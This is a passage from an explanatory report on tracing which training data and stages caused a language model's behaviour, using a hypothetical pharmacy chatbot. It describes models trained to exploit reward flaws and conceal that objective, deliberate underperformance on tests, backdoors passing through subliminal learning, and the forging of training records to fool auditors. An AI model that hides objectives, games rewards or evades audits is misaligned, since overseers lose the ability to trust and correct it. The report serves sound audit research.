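
Texts that share only a topic can score 0.75 to 0.90. Texts that score 0.95 match much more closely, but the model may have remembered a template and filled in its own numbers, as with the equations. There is no obvious boundary between the pizza problem at 0.94, which the threshold excludes, and Emily's height at 0.95.

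Small shared oddities are better evidence than the score. In the pair about 5184, both solutions write 12³ × 6⁴ as "(12)3 x 64", apparently because someone copied the text without its superscripts. A model would not make that mistake just from knowing the topic.

The chat template had a modest effect. In a sample of 1,000 outputs for each prompt, the average score of the closest match was 0.892 with the template and 0.857 with only the marker that begins any text. The pairs printed in the paper with scores in this range share little more than a topic, so most outputs are not memorised by the paper's own standard. Barbero and colleagues don't report how many outputs from the base model, which was not trained on the fine-tuning data, score above 0.95. That count would be a useful control.

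Even a genuine match doesn't identify the stage. The fine-tuning examples that the model reproduced best tended to have similar examples in the pre-training and mid-training data. Supervised fine-tuning also usually trains the model only on the answer, so the question shouldn't be learned directly at all. Barbero and colleagues suggest that training on an answer A can nevertheless make its question Q more probable:

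change in log P(Q) ≈ η × ∇log P(A given Q) · ∇log P(Q)

where η is the learning rate. The change is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. That could well happen, but the model may also have learned the question earlier, when it trained on every token. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Embedding scores have another drawback for the chatbot, because two leaflets that differ only in the dose would probably have a similarity score above 0.95. The auditor could sample text from the chatbot that closely resembles a leaflet, find a near-perfect match, and still not know whether the fine-tuning data contained the old dose or the current one.

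### Exercises from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not directly train a model to memorise the questions, so it is surprising when a model recites them. Barbero and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which its developers trained from the Qwen 2.5 base model by reinforcement learning on public maths problems. Some outputs contained a training question word for word, followed by the model's working and the correct answer. One of these questions was a polynomial division problem, which a model would not reproduce exactly by chance.

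They also found that many of the training questions became more probable after reinforcement learning, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This increase is better evidence about the stage than the recitation is, because Qwen's pre-training data are secret and could contain the same problems. But Barbero and colleagues report no comparison with similar problems that the developers left out of training. Training on maths questions could make maths questions in general more probable, as happened with scientific papers in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues.

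To use this test, an auditor could take matched pairs of exercises, one from the suspected training set and one written afterwards, and compare how much the probability of each rose from the base model to the final one. This requires access to the base model, token probabilities and a candidate set of exercises. Without them, an auditor who sees a model spontaneously write and solve maths problems can conclude only that it was trained on many maths problems at some stage.

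### Claude's character document

In November 2025 Richard Weiss extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens from Claude Opus 4.5. When he asked the model for its system prompt, some replies mentioned a section called "soul_overview". In his account, quoted in Willison's (2025) *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, he first suspected that the model had invented the section, because Claude models often invent parts of their system prompt. But when he regenerated one response ten times, the only difference was a missing parenthesis. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, he then had several instances of the model reconstruct the full text together.

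The document describes the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Weiss concluded that the model's weights contained it. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) quotes two of his reasons: "Too stable to be pure inference. Too lossy to be runtime injection." He meant that the text varied too little for the model to be making it up, and contained too many errors for the model to be copying it from its prompt. He also thought the text was too orderly to be random association, and that whole passages recurred too exactly to be paraphrases.

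The argument from stability is strong if the sampling was random. If a model gives each token in a 1,000-token passage a probability of 0.99, a new sample reproduces the whole passage about 0.004% of the time. The average probability has to be about 0.9999 for a 90% chance of reproducing it, and models rarely assign probabilities that high to prose they are inventing. But with little randomness in the sampling, an invented text would also come out the same each time. A simple control is to request a document with a made-up title under the same settings and check whether the output is equally stable.

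Regenerating one response also tests only one conversation. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* reports that Reddit users obtained identical snippets. That is better evidence than regenerating one response ten times, provided the users hadn't pasted parts of Weiss's text into their prompts.

The argument that the text did not come from a system prompt is somewhat weaker. A model can usually copy text from its prompt accurately, so errors suggest that it is recalling the text from training, but it may also garble a prompt that its developer has told it not to reveal. Where an API charges for every input token, a hidden prompt of 14,000 tokens should show up on the bill unless the provider leaves it out.

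On 1 December or shortly afterwards, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document. Willison quotes her as saying "we did train Claude on it, including in SL" (supervised learning). She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but most were "pretty faithful".

Before this confirmation, Weiss had good grounds to infer that a stable text of this kind existed, that the model had memorised it, and that Anthropic had probably written it, since it described Anthropic's plans for Claude and nobody had found it published. He could not tell how accurate the extraction was, because he had no original to compare it with. The model's ability to recite the document also could not show that it had shaped Claude's character, since a model can memorise a text that has little influence on its other outputs.

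Identifying the training stage also required information from the developer. An internal document about an assistant's character looks like post-training material, and Askell's statement supports that, but her word "including" means other stages may have been involved. Anthropic published a later version as Claude's constitution in January 2026 and wrote in the announcement that it uses the document "at various stages of the training process". Claude also uses it to produce further training data, such as conversations and rankings of possible answers. An outsider who assigned the document to supervised fine-tuning alone would probably have been wrong, and some of its effect may come through training examples that never quote it.

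The extraction also can't be checked word for word against the published text, because Anthropic had continued to revise the document in the meantime. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the published version at more than 35,000 tokens, well over twice the length of what Weiss recovered.

### Rare tokens in gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but described its training data only briefly, so outside researchers looked for traces of the data in the model's vocabulary. A model receives each token as a number, not as letters, and looks up a row of learned values for it. If a rare phrase is a single token that never occurred in training, that row contains no information about what the phrase means.

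The vocabulary of gpt-oss has 201,088 tokens, about 936 of which have unusually short rows, with values close to zero. Many of these are reserved markers that OpenAI probably never used, which is consistent with training having hardly changed their rows. The non-English tokens with the longest rows include many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. Their presence in the vocabulary is evidence only of what was in the text OpenAI used to build it, which may differ from the text it trained the models on.

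GPT-5 uses essentially the same vocabulary as the open model gpt-oss, so researchers can test GPT-5 with odd tokens found in gpt-oss. An independent analysis in September 2025 tested whether both models could translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens, with four attempts at each. GPT-5 translated about a third of them correctly every time and failed completely on many others. Claude, the control, translated them all, so the task was possible. The best explanation is that GPT-5 had seen some of these tokens in training and not others. These results are unusually direct evidence of what was in a closed model's training data.

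The evidence is about phrases, not websites. Recognition was more common for phrases with more search results on GitHub, a code-sharing site (rank correlation 0.45). GitHub hosts lists of terms for content filters to block, and OpenAI may have trained on those lists without collecting any pages from the websites themselves.

The attempt to infer the training stage from the rows is much less convincing. Among the English tokens, "code", "accordingly", "Moreover" and "Let's" have some of the longest rows. This could mean that reinforcement learning on programming tasks came last, and that the rows of all other tokens had shrunk a little by then. It could also mean that words common in reasoning received larger updates throughout training. OpenAI's model card describes pre-training data "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge", so the emphasis on code may date from pre-training.

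If gpt-oss produces maths and code when it writes without a prompt, that fits reinforcement learning on graded exercises, but it also fits the pre-training data that OpenAI describes. Such output is therefore limited evidence of which training stage produced it.

### A habit that only the developer could trace

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to the training of "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. By these figures, Nerdy mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

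An outsider could have discovered that pattern by asking the same questions under each personality. But the pattern would have suggested that Nerdy's system prompt was the cause, which is wrong or at least incomplete. Gizmodo quotes an instruction in that prompt to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which might seem enough to explain occasional mentions of goblins.

OpenAI had the outputs from reinforcement learning and their scores. It used its coding agent to compare outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs that didn't, and found that one reward signal gave higher scores to those that did. This could have happened even if no document in the training data mentioned goblins. The habit then spread to other personalities, which OpenAI attributes partly to later training that reinforced it. By that point, a third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy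 personality, and neither its system prompt nor its rewards would have been an obvious explanation for those.

The wrong dose could have a similar history. A scoring rule that favoured short, definite answers might have rewarded the old dose over a cautious reply that told the customer to ask a pharmacist.

### Behaviour that passes between models and stages

Barbero and colleagues also showed how much distillation can transfer from one model to another. They trained the base version of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 filtered outputs of the kind they had extracted, instead of the original fine-tuning data. The resulting model scored 78% on the GSM8K maths benchmark, against 74% for a model trained on the original data, but it did much worse at following precise instructions (50% versus 66%).

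A model trained in this way may recite fine-tuning examples that its developer never possessed. The auditor could correctly conclude that the chatbot learned the old dose during fine-tuning, yet find no leaflet or careless pharmacist as the source, if the supplier had generated the answers with a larger model that learned the dose in pre-training.

Later stages can also bring out something that earlier ones taught. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 7B could recall information given earlier in the prompt. The base model failed in 194 of 400 cases, and the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning failed in 58. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, could extract the relevant information with 79% accuracy from the base model and 95% after fine-tuning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better use of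 information that the base model already represented. The paper explicitly leaves open which stage formed the representation.

In such cases the question "which stage caused it?" may have more than one correct answer. Suppose a developer could retrain the chatbot with and without the old leaflets in pre-training, and with careful or careless answers in fine-tuning, and found these probabilities of the old dose:

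| | Careful fine-tuning answers | Careless fine-tuning answers |
|---|---|---|
| No old leaflets in pre-training | 1% | 5% |
| Old leaflets in pre-training | 4% | 90% |

Removing either the leaflets or the careless answers would nearly eliminate the error. The base model test would attribute the error to whichever stage made the larger visible change, probably fine-tuning, even though the leaflets were just as necessary.

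A later stage can also hide the effect of its own data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained several hundred checkpoints on different mixtures of politically slanted data. Supervised fine-tuning on mixtures at one end of the range made a model lean Republican, and mixtures at the other end made it lean Democratic. In one sequence, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the Republican end, applied preference tuning on the Democratic end, and finished with reinforcement learning. The model ended up in the same political category whichever end the reinforcement learning mixture came from, so an auditor couldn't tell from the category alone which mixture the last stage had used.

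The auditor may not need to know which stage introduced the error to get it fixed. If the supplier can replace the fine-tuning answers cheaply, it can train a new version from the same base model and measure how often the old dose appears. A large drop would show that the better answers fix the error, whether or not the original ones introduced it.

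## What can no examination of a finished model settle?

Better tools could settle some of the open questions about the pharmacy's chatbot. A more sensitive membership test might detect a leaflet that today's tests miss, and an influence estimate that needs less computation could cover a larger corpus. Other questions would stay open even with perfect tools and unlimited computing power, because the weights don't contain the answers.

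### Different data can produce the same weights

Take the smallest possible model, a single number w, which training moves towards the numbers in a dataset. If the loss is the average squared error, then

gradient = average of 2(w − x) over the dataset = 2(w − mean of the dataset)

The datasets {1, 5} and {2, 4} both have a mean of 3. If training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.25, the first gradient is −6 for either dataset, and w moves to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, and eventually settles at 3. Someone who has the final model, or even every intermediate value of w, can't tell which dataset produced it. The final value does rule out some datasets, such as {1, 2}, whose mean is 1.5.

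Large models have the same ambiguity, as a simple count shows. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter is a file of 128 billion bits. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens holds far more information, even if each token adds only one bit that the preceding text didn't already determine. With the training recipe and random seed fixed, each corpus produces one file. There are vastly more possible corpora than possible files, so many corpora must produce the same file. The argument doesn't identify those corpora, so it doesn't prove that the chatbot's exact weights could have come from a corpus without the old leaflets.

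Long recitations are still strong evidence despite this ambiguity. It matters more for membership tests, whose false-positive rate an outsider can't measure.

### Can a developer rewrite the training record?

The auditor might ask the developer for a training record that lists each step's batch of examples and the weights before and after it. The auditor could then repeat any step and compare the result with the recorded weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a developer could falsify such a record after training, which they call forging. In their scenario, a developer must prove that it retrained a model without someone's data. Instead of retraining, it leaves the weights unchanged, draws many alternative batches that lack the unwanted example, and records the one whose update comes closest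 to the original. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers using the same trick to rebut a claim that a text was in the training data.

Forging works because each training step uses an average. If individual gradients vary around their mean with total variance σ², then for a batch of b examples

probability that the batch's gradient is at least ε from the mean ≤ σ² / (bε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. Two large batches of the same kind of data therefore give nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues prove that a developer who can choose the batch size and keep collecting data can meet any tolerance above zero, even with a dataset that shares no example with the original. But both datasets must come from the same distribution, so the substitute for a set of old leaflets would be more text of the same kind.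 The theorem is therefore a bigger problem for claims about membership than for claims about composition.

In one experiment, a small network was trained to read handwritten digits, using batches of 1,000. The forged steps missed the recorded weights by about one millionth, measured as the distance between the two lists of weights. The main dispute is whether that is small enough. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Teodora Baluta and colleagues, gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given step, and reports that every checkpoint they sampled met those conditions. Baluta proposed using the test to resolve lawsuits over training data.

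In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) explain that Baluta and colleagues would accept no error, because they expect a repeated step to match exactly on the original hardware and software. An auditor often won't have the original hardware, so Suliman and colleagues measured how much honest repetitions differ. For a similar digit-reading network, the difference was about 10⁻⁸ on the same processor and 10⁻⁷ on a different model of processor. Forgeries that replaced whole batches produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than honest ones at ordinary precision, and about 100 times larger in bfloat16, a less precise number format. An auditor who sets the tolerance carefully would catch these forgeries.

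The gap between forging errors and honest ones is smaller when a developer wants to hide only one leaflet. With one example replaced in a batch of 100, in bfloat16, forging errors were sometimes no larger than honest ones. But forging errors varied greatly over the course of training, and the developer would have to forge every step in which the leaflet appeared.

Suliman and colleagues proved that exact forgery is impossible in a fully connected network that trains on one example at a time, because two different examples can't give the same gradient. When the batch is larger and the first layer is small enough relative to it, infinitely many other batches give exactly the same gradient. But most of these contain images with pixel values outside the permitted range, and the researchers conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025)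 proves that forging data become extremely rare as the tolerance shrinks, but it doesn't prove that a determined developer can't find any.

Nobody has either demonstrated a forgery that would reliably fool a careful verifier or proved that one is impossible. The largest network that Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million parameters, far fewer than the chatbot has.

The critics' replies show that a particular training step, between two known sets of weights, is hard to explain with other data. None of them helps an auditor who has only the finished model. Without the intermediate weights, the auditor has no steps to check, and training on a different corpus could have produced the same final weights through different steps.

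A committed training record would help most. During training, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each batch and checkpoint, which reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if someone changed them later. This prevents the developer from rewriting the record after a complaint. The developer could still fingerprint false batches from the start, so the auditor also has to repeat some training steps. Random checks can catch widespread fraud but are likely to miss a single concealed document. If 10 steps in a million are false, 1,000 random checks have about a 1% chance of hitting one. Suliman and colleagues point out that repeating every step may be impossible for large models trained on web-scale data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) instead proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the data.

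### Too little room for the corpus

A model can't keep a copy of most of what it trains on. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much it can keep by training small models on random tokens. Random tokens contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model gives a sequence probability p, then

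bits stored = 704 + log₂ p

A model that has learned nothing assigns the sequence a probability of p = 2⁻⁷⁰⁴ and scores 0, while a model that is certain of the sequence scores 704. As the researchers added sequences, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off, at about 25.1 million for a model with 6.86 million parameters. That is enough for about 35,700 sequences. Across models, the limit was usually around 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

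This estimate comes from models with the GPT-2 architecture and at most 20 million parameters. It is a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Other set-ups give lower numbers. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for stored facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 in an experiment with random labels.

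At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens are 60 TB of raw text, so the model has room for 0.006% of it. Morris and colleagues put a corpus of this size at 7 TB, which would raise the share to 0.05%, but that is less than half a byte per token and would fit only heavily compressed text. The share is small whatever the exact capacity per parameter, because the whole 16 GB file of weights is less than 0.03% of 60 TB.

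If this capacity were divided evenly, a 500-token leaflet would get about one bit, enough to double the probability that the model assigns to it. If the leaflet's wording carries two bits of information per token, the model needs about 1,000 bits to reproduce it from memory. Models divide their capacity unevenly, which is how Llama 3.1 70B could memorise an entire Harry Potter novel, but each text that a model stores in full leaves less room for the others.

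Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text from which they had removed all duplicates. A model trained on a small dataset could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. When the dataset was large enough, the model completed training passages no more often than passages outside the training set, so its successes came from learning how such texts generally continue. Real corpora contain repeated text, which is one reason extraction still works on commercial models.

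A model can retain a document's effect on its behaviour without retaining the wording, because a behaviour takes much less information to store than a text. Specifying one dose out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, a hundredth of what the leaflet's wording needs, and hundreds of leaflets with the same dose can share those 10 bits. The model may therefore retain the old dose but nothing that identifies any of the leaflets.

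Better extraction methods could recover more of what a model has stored, but no method can recover a text that left no trace in the model. An auditor with the corpus could find such a text by searching for it. Intermediate checkpoints would help with text that the model memorised early in training and later forgot.

### Training data unrelated to the behaviour

Even a complete corpus may not be enough if the auditor searches it for the wrong thing. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that have no apparent connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat part of it:

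1. The researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait, for instance by telling it that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers. (Cloud and colleagues also used computer code and written-out reasoning.)
3. A filter discards any answer that contains something other than numbers in the right format.
4. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without ever seeing the instruction about owls.
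5. A control student trains on lists from a model that had no such instruction.

In the replication, Qwen 2.5 7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher with that preference, and in 0.06% after training on the control lists. The trait also transferred through chess moves, but generally less strongly.

Subliminal learning is also erratic. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists from teachers that preferred those animals. Nief, Fu and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1 in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). In one test, a student chose wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%.

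Their title refers to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lightweight form of fine-tuning that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. The number of directions is called the rank. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights, and the strongest transfer at middling ranks. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. With about 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, the student named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more lists than rank 2 did. Other ways of restraining the change in the weights also strengthened transfer, so LoRA itself is probably not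 the cause.

Transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this in terms of the model's activations. Telling the teacher to love owls shifts its activations in some direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student can predict those numbers better by learning the same shift, which also makes it love owls. In a different base model, the same numbers correspond less well to that shift. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

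*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more serious traits can also transfer, such as a backdoor and a tendency to cheat when the model acts as an agent, though again the result depended on the exact set-up. In all these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher its trait, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that naturally arising biases may transfer differently. Nobody has shown that a drug dose can transfer this way, but a supplier can't rule it out if it trained the chatbot on harmless exercises generated by a model that had learned the old dose.

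An auditor who searched such data for the painkiller, the dose or similar wording would find nothing. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists, and its AUC was 0.53, barely above chance. Examining the weights could also mislead. A tool that compared the student with its base model could correctly detect a new preference for owls but wrongly report that the training data was about owls.

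In a related technique, logit-linear selection, the biased model doesn't write any data. Feng and colleagues describe how researchers take an existing set of paired answers and score each pair by

w = (preference for the better answer, with the biasing instruction) − (the same preference, without it)

where preference means the difference in log-probability between the two answers. Training on only the highest-scoring pairs can give a student the bias. Every document may be innocent, and the cause lies in which ones the developer kept. To find it, the auditor would need the discarded pairs as well as the final dataset.

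An auditor with the full data might be able to use a similar score as a detector by instructing the base model to recommend the old dose and checking whether the fine-tuning examples become more probable on average than under a neutral instruction. Nobody in these studies tested this as an audit method, and the auditor would already have to suspect the right trait. A record of which model generated each part of the data, and with what instructions, would be more useful than the text itself.

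### Many small causes

In subliminal learning, too, thousands of examples can produce an effect together. Feng and colleagues found that transfer grew with the number of different lists, and that repeating a small set did not make up for having fewer. With 10,000 lists, students trained at high ranks barely acquired the trait.

Suppose 10,000 forum posts, articles and leaflets each make the chatbot slightly more likely to give the old dose. In a simple model, the log-odds of the old dose, log(p / (1 − p)), start at −5 with none of these documents, and each document adds 0.0007. All 10,000 together bring the log-odds to 2.

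| Documents removed | Probability of the old dose after retraining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% |
| 1 | 88.1% |
| 100 | 87.3% |
| 1,000 | 78.6% |
| 5,000 | 18.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% |

Removing one document lowers the probability by about 0.007 percentage points. If chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting that change with 80% probability at a 5% false-positive rate would take about 900,000 runs with the document and as many without it. Suliman and colleagues describe the same effect within a single training step, where the other examples in a large batch "drowned out" the one the researchers replaced.

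Removing half of the 300 copied leaflets might change nothing, because the model would still learn the dose from the rest. But in this case, removing half of the documents would prevent most of the errors.

No single document is responsible, so better attribution methods can't find one. Even an auditor with the whole corpus and unlimited computing power would find that each document had almost no influence. The auditor could still ask which group of documents matters, but would need the corpus to define the groups and the means to retrain at least a smaller model without them. Intermediate checkpoints would show whether the probability of the old dose rose gradually, as we would expect from many small causes, or jumped at one point. If it jumped, the auditor could use a committed training record to identify the batches to examine.

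## Is black-box access enough for a rigorous audit?

Developers have an interest in showing outsiders as little as possible. When Google lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated in their 2024 paper and argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. The paper surveys techniques but doesn't measure how much an audit improves with more access. Others have since tried to measure this, and not all of their results favour more access.

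### Five limitations and a reply

Casper and colleagues list five limitations of black-box audits. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms at her own company, answered each of them in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

| Limitation | Casper and colleagues' reason | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|---|
| No general understanding | There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors guess which ones matter and can miss jailbreaks and backdoors | She uses all the historical data she can get, which show how the system treated real people |
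| No separate study of components | The auditor can't test a model apart from its input and output filters | True, but an audit decides whether something is going wrong, not where |
| Misleading results | The choice of inputs biases the findings, and a developer that knows the test can adjust the answers | The underlying reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a battery of tests |
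| Unreliable explanations | Methods that vary the inputs often misidentify causes, and models' accounts of their own reasoning tend to be unfaithful | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
| Little help with repairs | The main remedy is training on the failed examples, which may leave the underlying fault in place | True, but repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor paid to make them would have a conflict of interest |

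Only the point about components concerns training data, and only in part. Under that point, Casper and colleagues add that datasets can help auditors check for privacy and copyright problems and avoid contaminated tests.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" makes its main argument about training data in its discussion of outside-the-box access. Audits of widely used public datasets found hateful and sexual content, including child-abuse material, that others had overlooked. With the data, an auditor can also look for text that an attacker planted to change the model's behaviour, judge whether the developer used copyrighted works lawfully, and trace a problem to its source. Knowing how the developer collected the data also helps the auditor decide which biases to test for, for example if an unrepresentative group of people wrote the example answers.

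The main argument for white-box access is that it helps auditors find failures. With gradients, a program can search for harmful inputs much more efficiently than by trial and error. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were white-box attacks that researchers developed on open models and then transferred. An auditor with the weights can also disturb the model's activations directly, which may expose a failure whose trigger nobody would guess. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether harmful abilities remain after safety training.

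Casper and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of what a model's internals could reveal. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. Queries can only produce examples of its answers. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations which kind of user was speaking, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt in this way, although a better classifier might detect the difference.

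The paper's two conclusions are more modest than its title, and neither implies that a black-box audit is worthless. The first is that auditors should disclose what access they had and which methods they used, because readers can't interpret the results otherwise. The second is that white-box and outside-the-box access allow "substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone", so audits that call for more scrutiny should come with more access.

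### Harm and origin

O'Neil is right about audits that test whether a system harms a known group of people. To find out whether the pharmacy's chatbot endangers customers, an auditor should count how many of its past conversations about the painkiller contain the old dose. This needs no gradients, and it covers phrasings the auditor would never have thought of. A regulator could order the pharmacy to withdraw the chatbot on that evidence alone.

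But O'Neil also needs historical data, which she gets from companies that cooperate or from regulators that insist on it, so someone with only an API key couldn't do the same audit. Casper and colleagues count information about deployment as outside-the-box access, so in their terms O'Neil combines black-box and outside-the-box access.

Historical data also say little about rare failures. If 10,000 logged conversations contain no wrong dose, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.03%, since

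(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

At that rate, ten million conversations could still include 3,000 wrong answers. The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the logs, so it doesn't cover a backdoor phrase that nobody has used yet. A model that isn't yet on the market has no logs.

Her reply about misleading results works if the tests are hard to predict. A developer that knows the questions can make the chatbot pass the tests consistently without fixing anything else.

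O'Neil's reply offers no method for finding the origin of a behaviour. Suppose two pharmacy chatbots give the old dose equally often and in the same words, but one learned it from leaflets in pre-training and the other from careless fine-tuning answers. Their logs could be identical, but replacing the fine-tuning answers would fix only the second chatbot. Explaining this difference requires establishing what each chatbot would have done with different training data, which can't be done by counting wrong answers.

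O'Neil would probably say that this is no longer an audit. That is a reasonable use of the word, but someone still has to find the cause. Her worry about conflicts of interest applies to people who are paid for repairs, and accident investigators routinely find causes without making the repairs. She also has a low opinion of explanations, but the ones she objects to are accounts of how an algorithm thinks. The claim that a chatbot trained without the old leaflets would give the current dose is a prediction, which a developer could test by retraining.

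### Measuring what access is worth

O'Neil's view of discrimination audits has since found some experimental support. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits in which they varied three resources: how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a neural network the auditor could train to analyse the results. (They call the queries "data". The study doesn't test access to training data.)

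At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's output. Higher levels added its raw scores and then its hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. For every combination of resources, the researchers trained analysing networks on cases with known answers and kept the best result. By comparing combinations that performed equally well, they could estimate, for example, how many extra queries would make up for less access.

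| Task | Models audited | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far a model's average predictions for two groups differ | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and the size of the analysing network |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first hidden layer that the auditor could see |

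The result for the fairness gap agrees with elementary statistics. Suppose a model approves or rejects applicants, and the auditor compares approval rates p₁ and p₂ using m queries for each group. The standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/m + p₂(1 − p₂)/m )

When approval rates are near 50%, the standard error of the gap between two groups' rates is about 10 percentage points with 50 queries per group and 1 point with 5,000. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor who wants a more precise estimate mainly needs more outputs.

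The task with the dishonest developer supports Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box audits can produce misleading results. If the developer may have tampered with the answers, consistent passes are weak evidence, and Goyal and colleagues found access to the model's internals decisive. However, they tested only small classifiers and one kind of tampering, so the result may not carry over to large language models. Their scores are also only lower bounds, because a better method might score higher with the same resources.

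More access didn't always help when Goyal and colleagues tested lie detectors on kinds of lies the detectors hadn't been trained on. Letting the detectors read more of the model's layers sometimes made no difference or made them worse, but a larger analysing network still helped.

### Looking for planted behaviours

Researchers can test auditors more directly by giving a model a secret and asking people to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to API access failed.

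The four-team experiment is the best-known experimental evidence for giving auditors more access, but it is limited. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result alone doesn't show which mattered.

Access to the training data could have given an auditing team a large advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues say the experiment inspired one of their methods, which trains a model on documents that describe the behaviour it should adopt. A team that could search such documents might find the secret by reading them, without analysing the weights, just as it could look up a drug dose that a model had learned from leaflets.

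Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a later game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again, so AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of human teams. It covers 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one on example conversations and the other on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train each version not to confess, producing two models from each version and 56 in total.

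The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and another model checked whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The table gives some of the success rates across all 56 models. In the first three rows, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the tool.

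| Tool | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose opening the agent supplies, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
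| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
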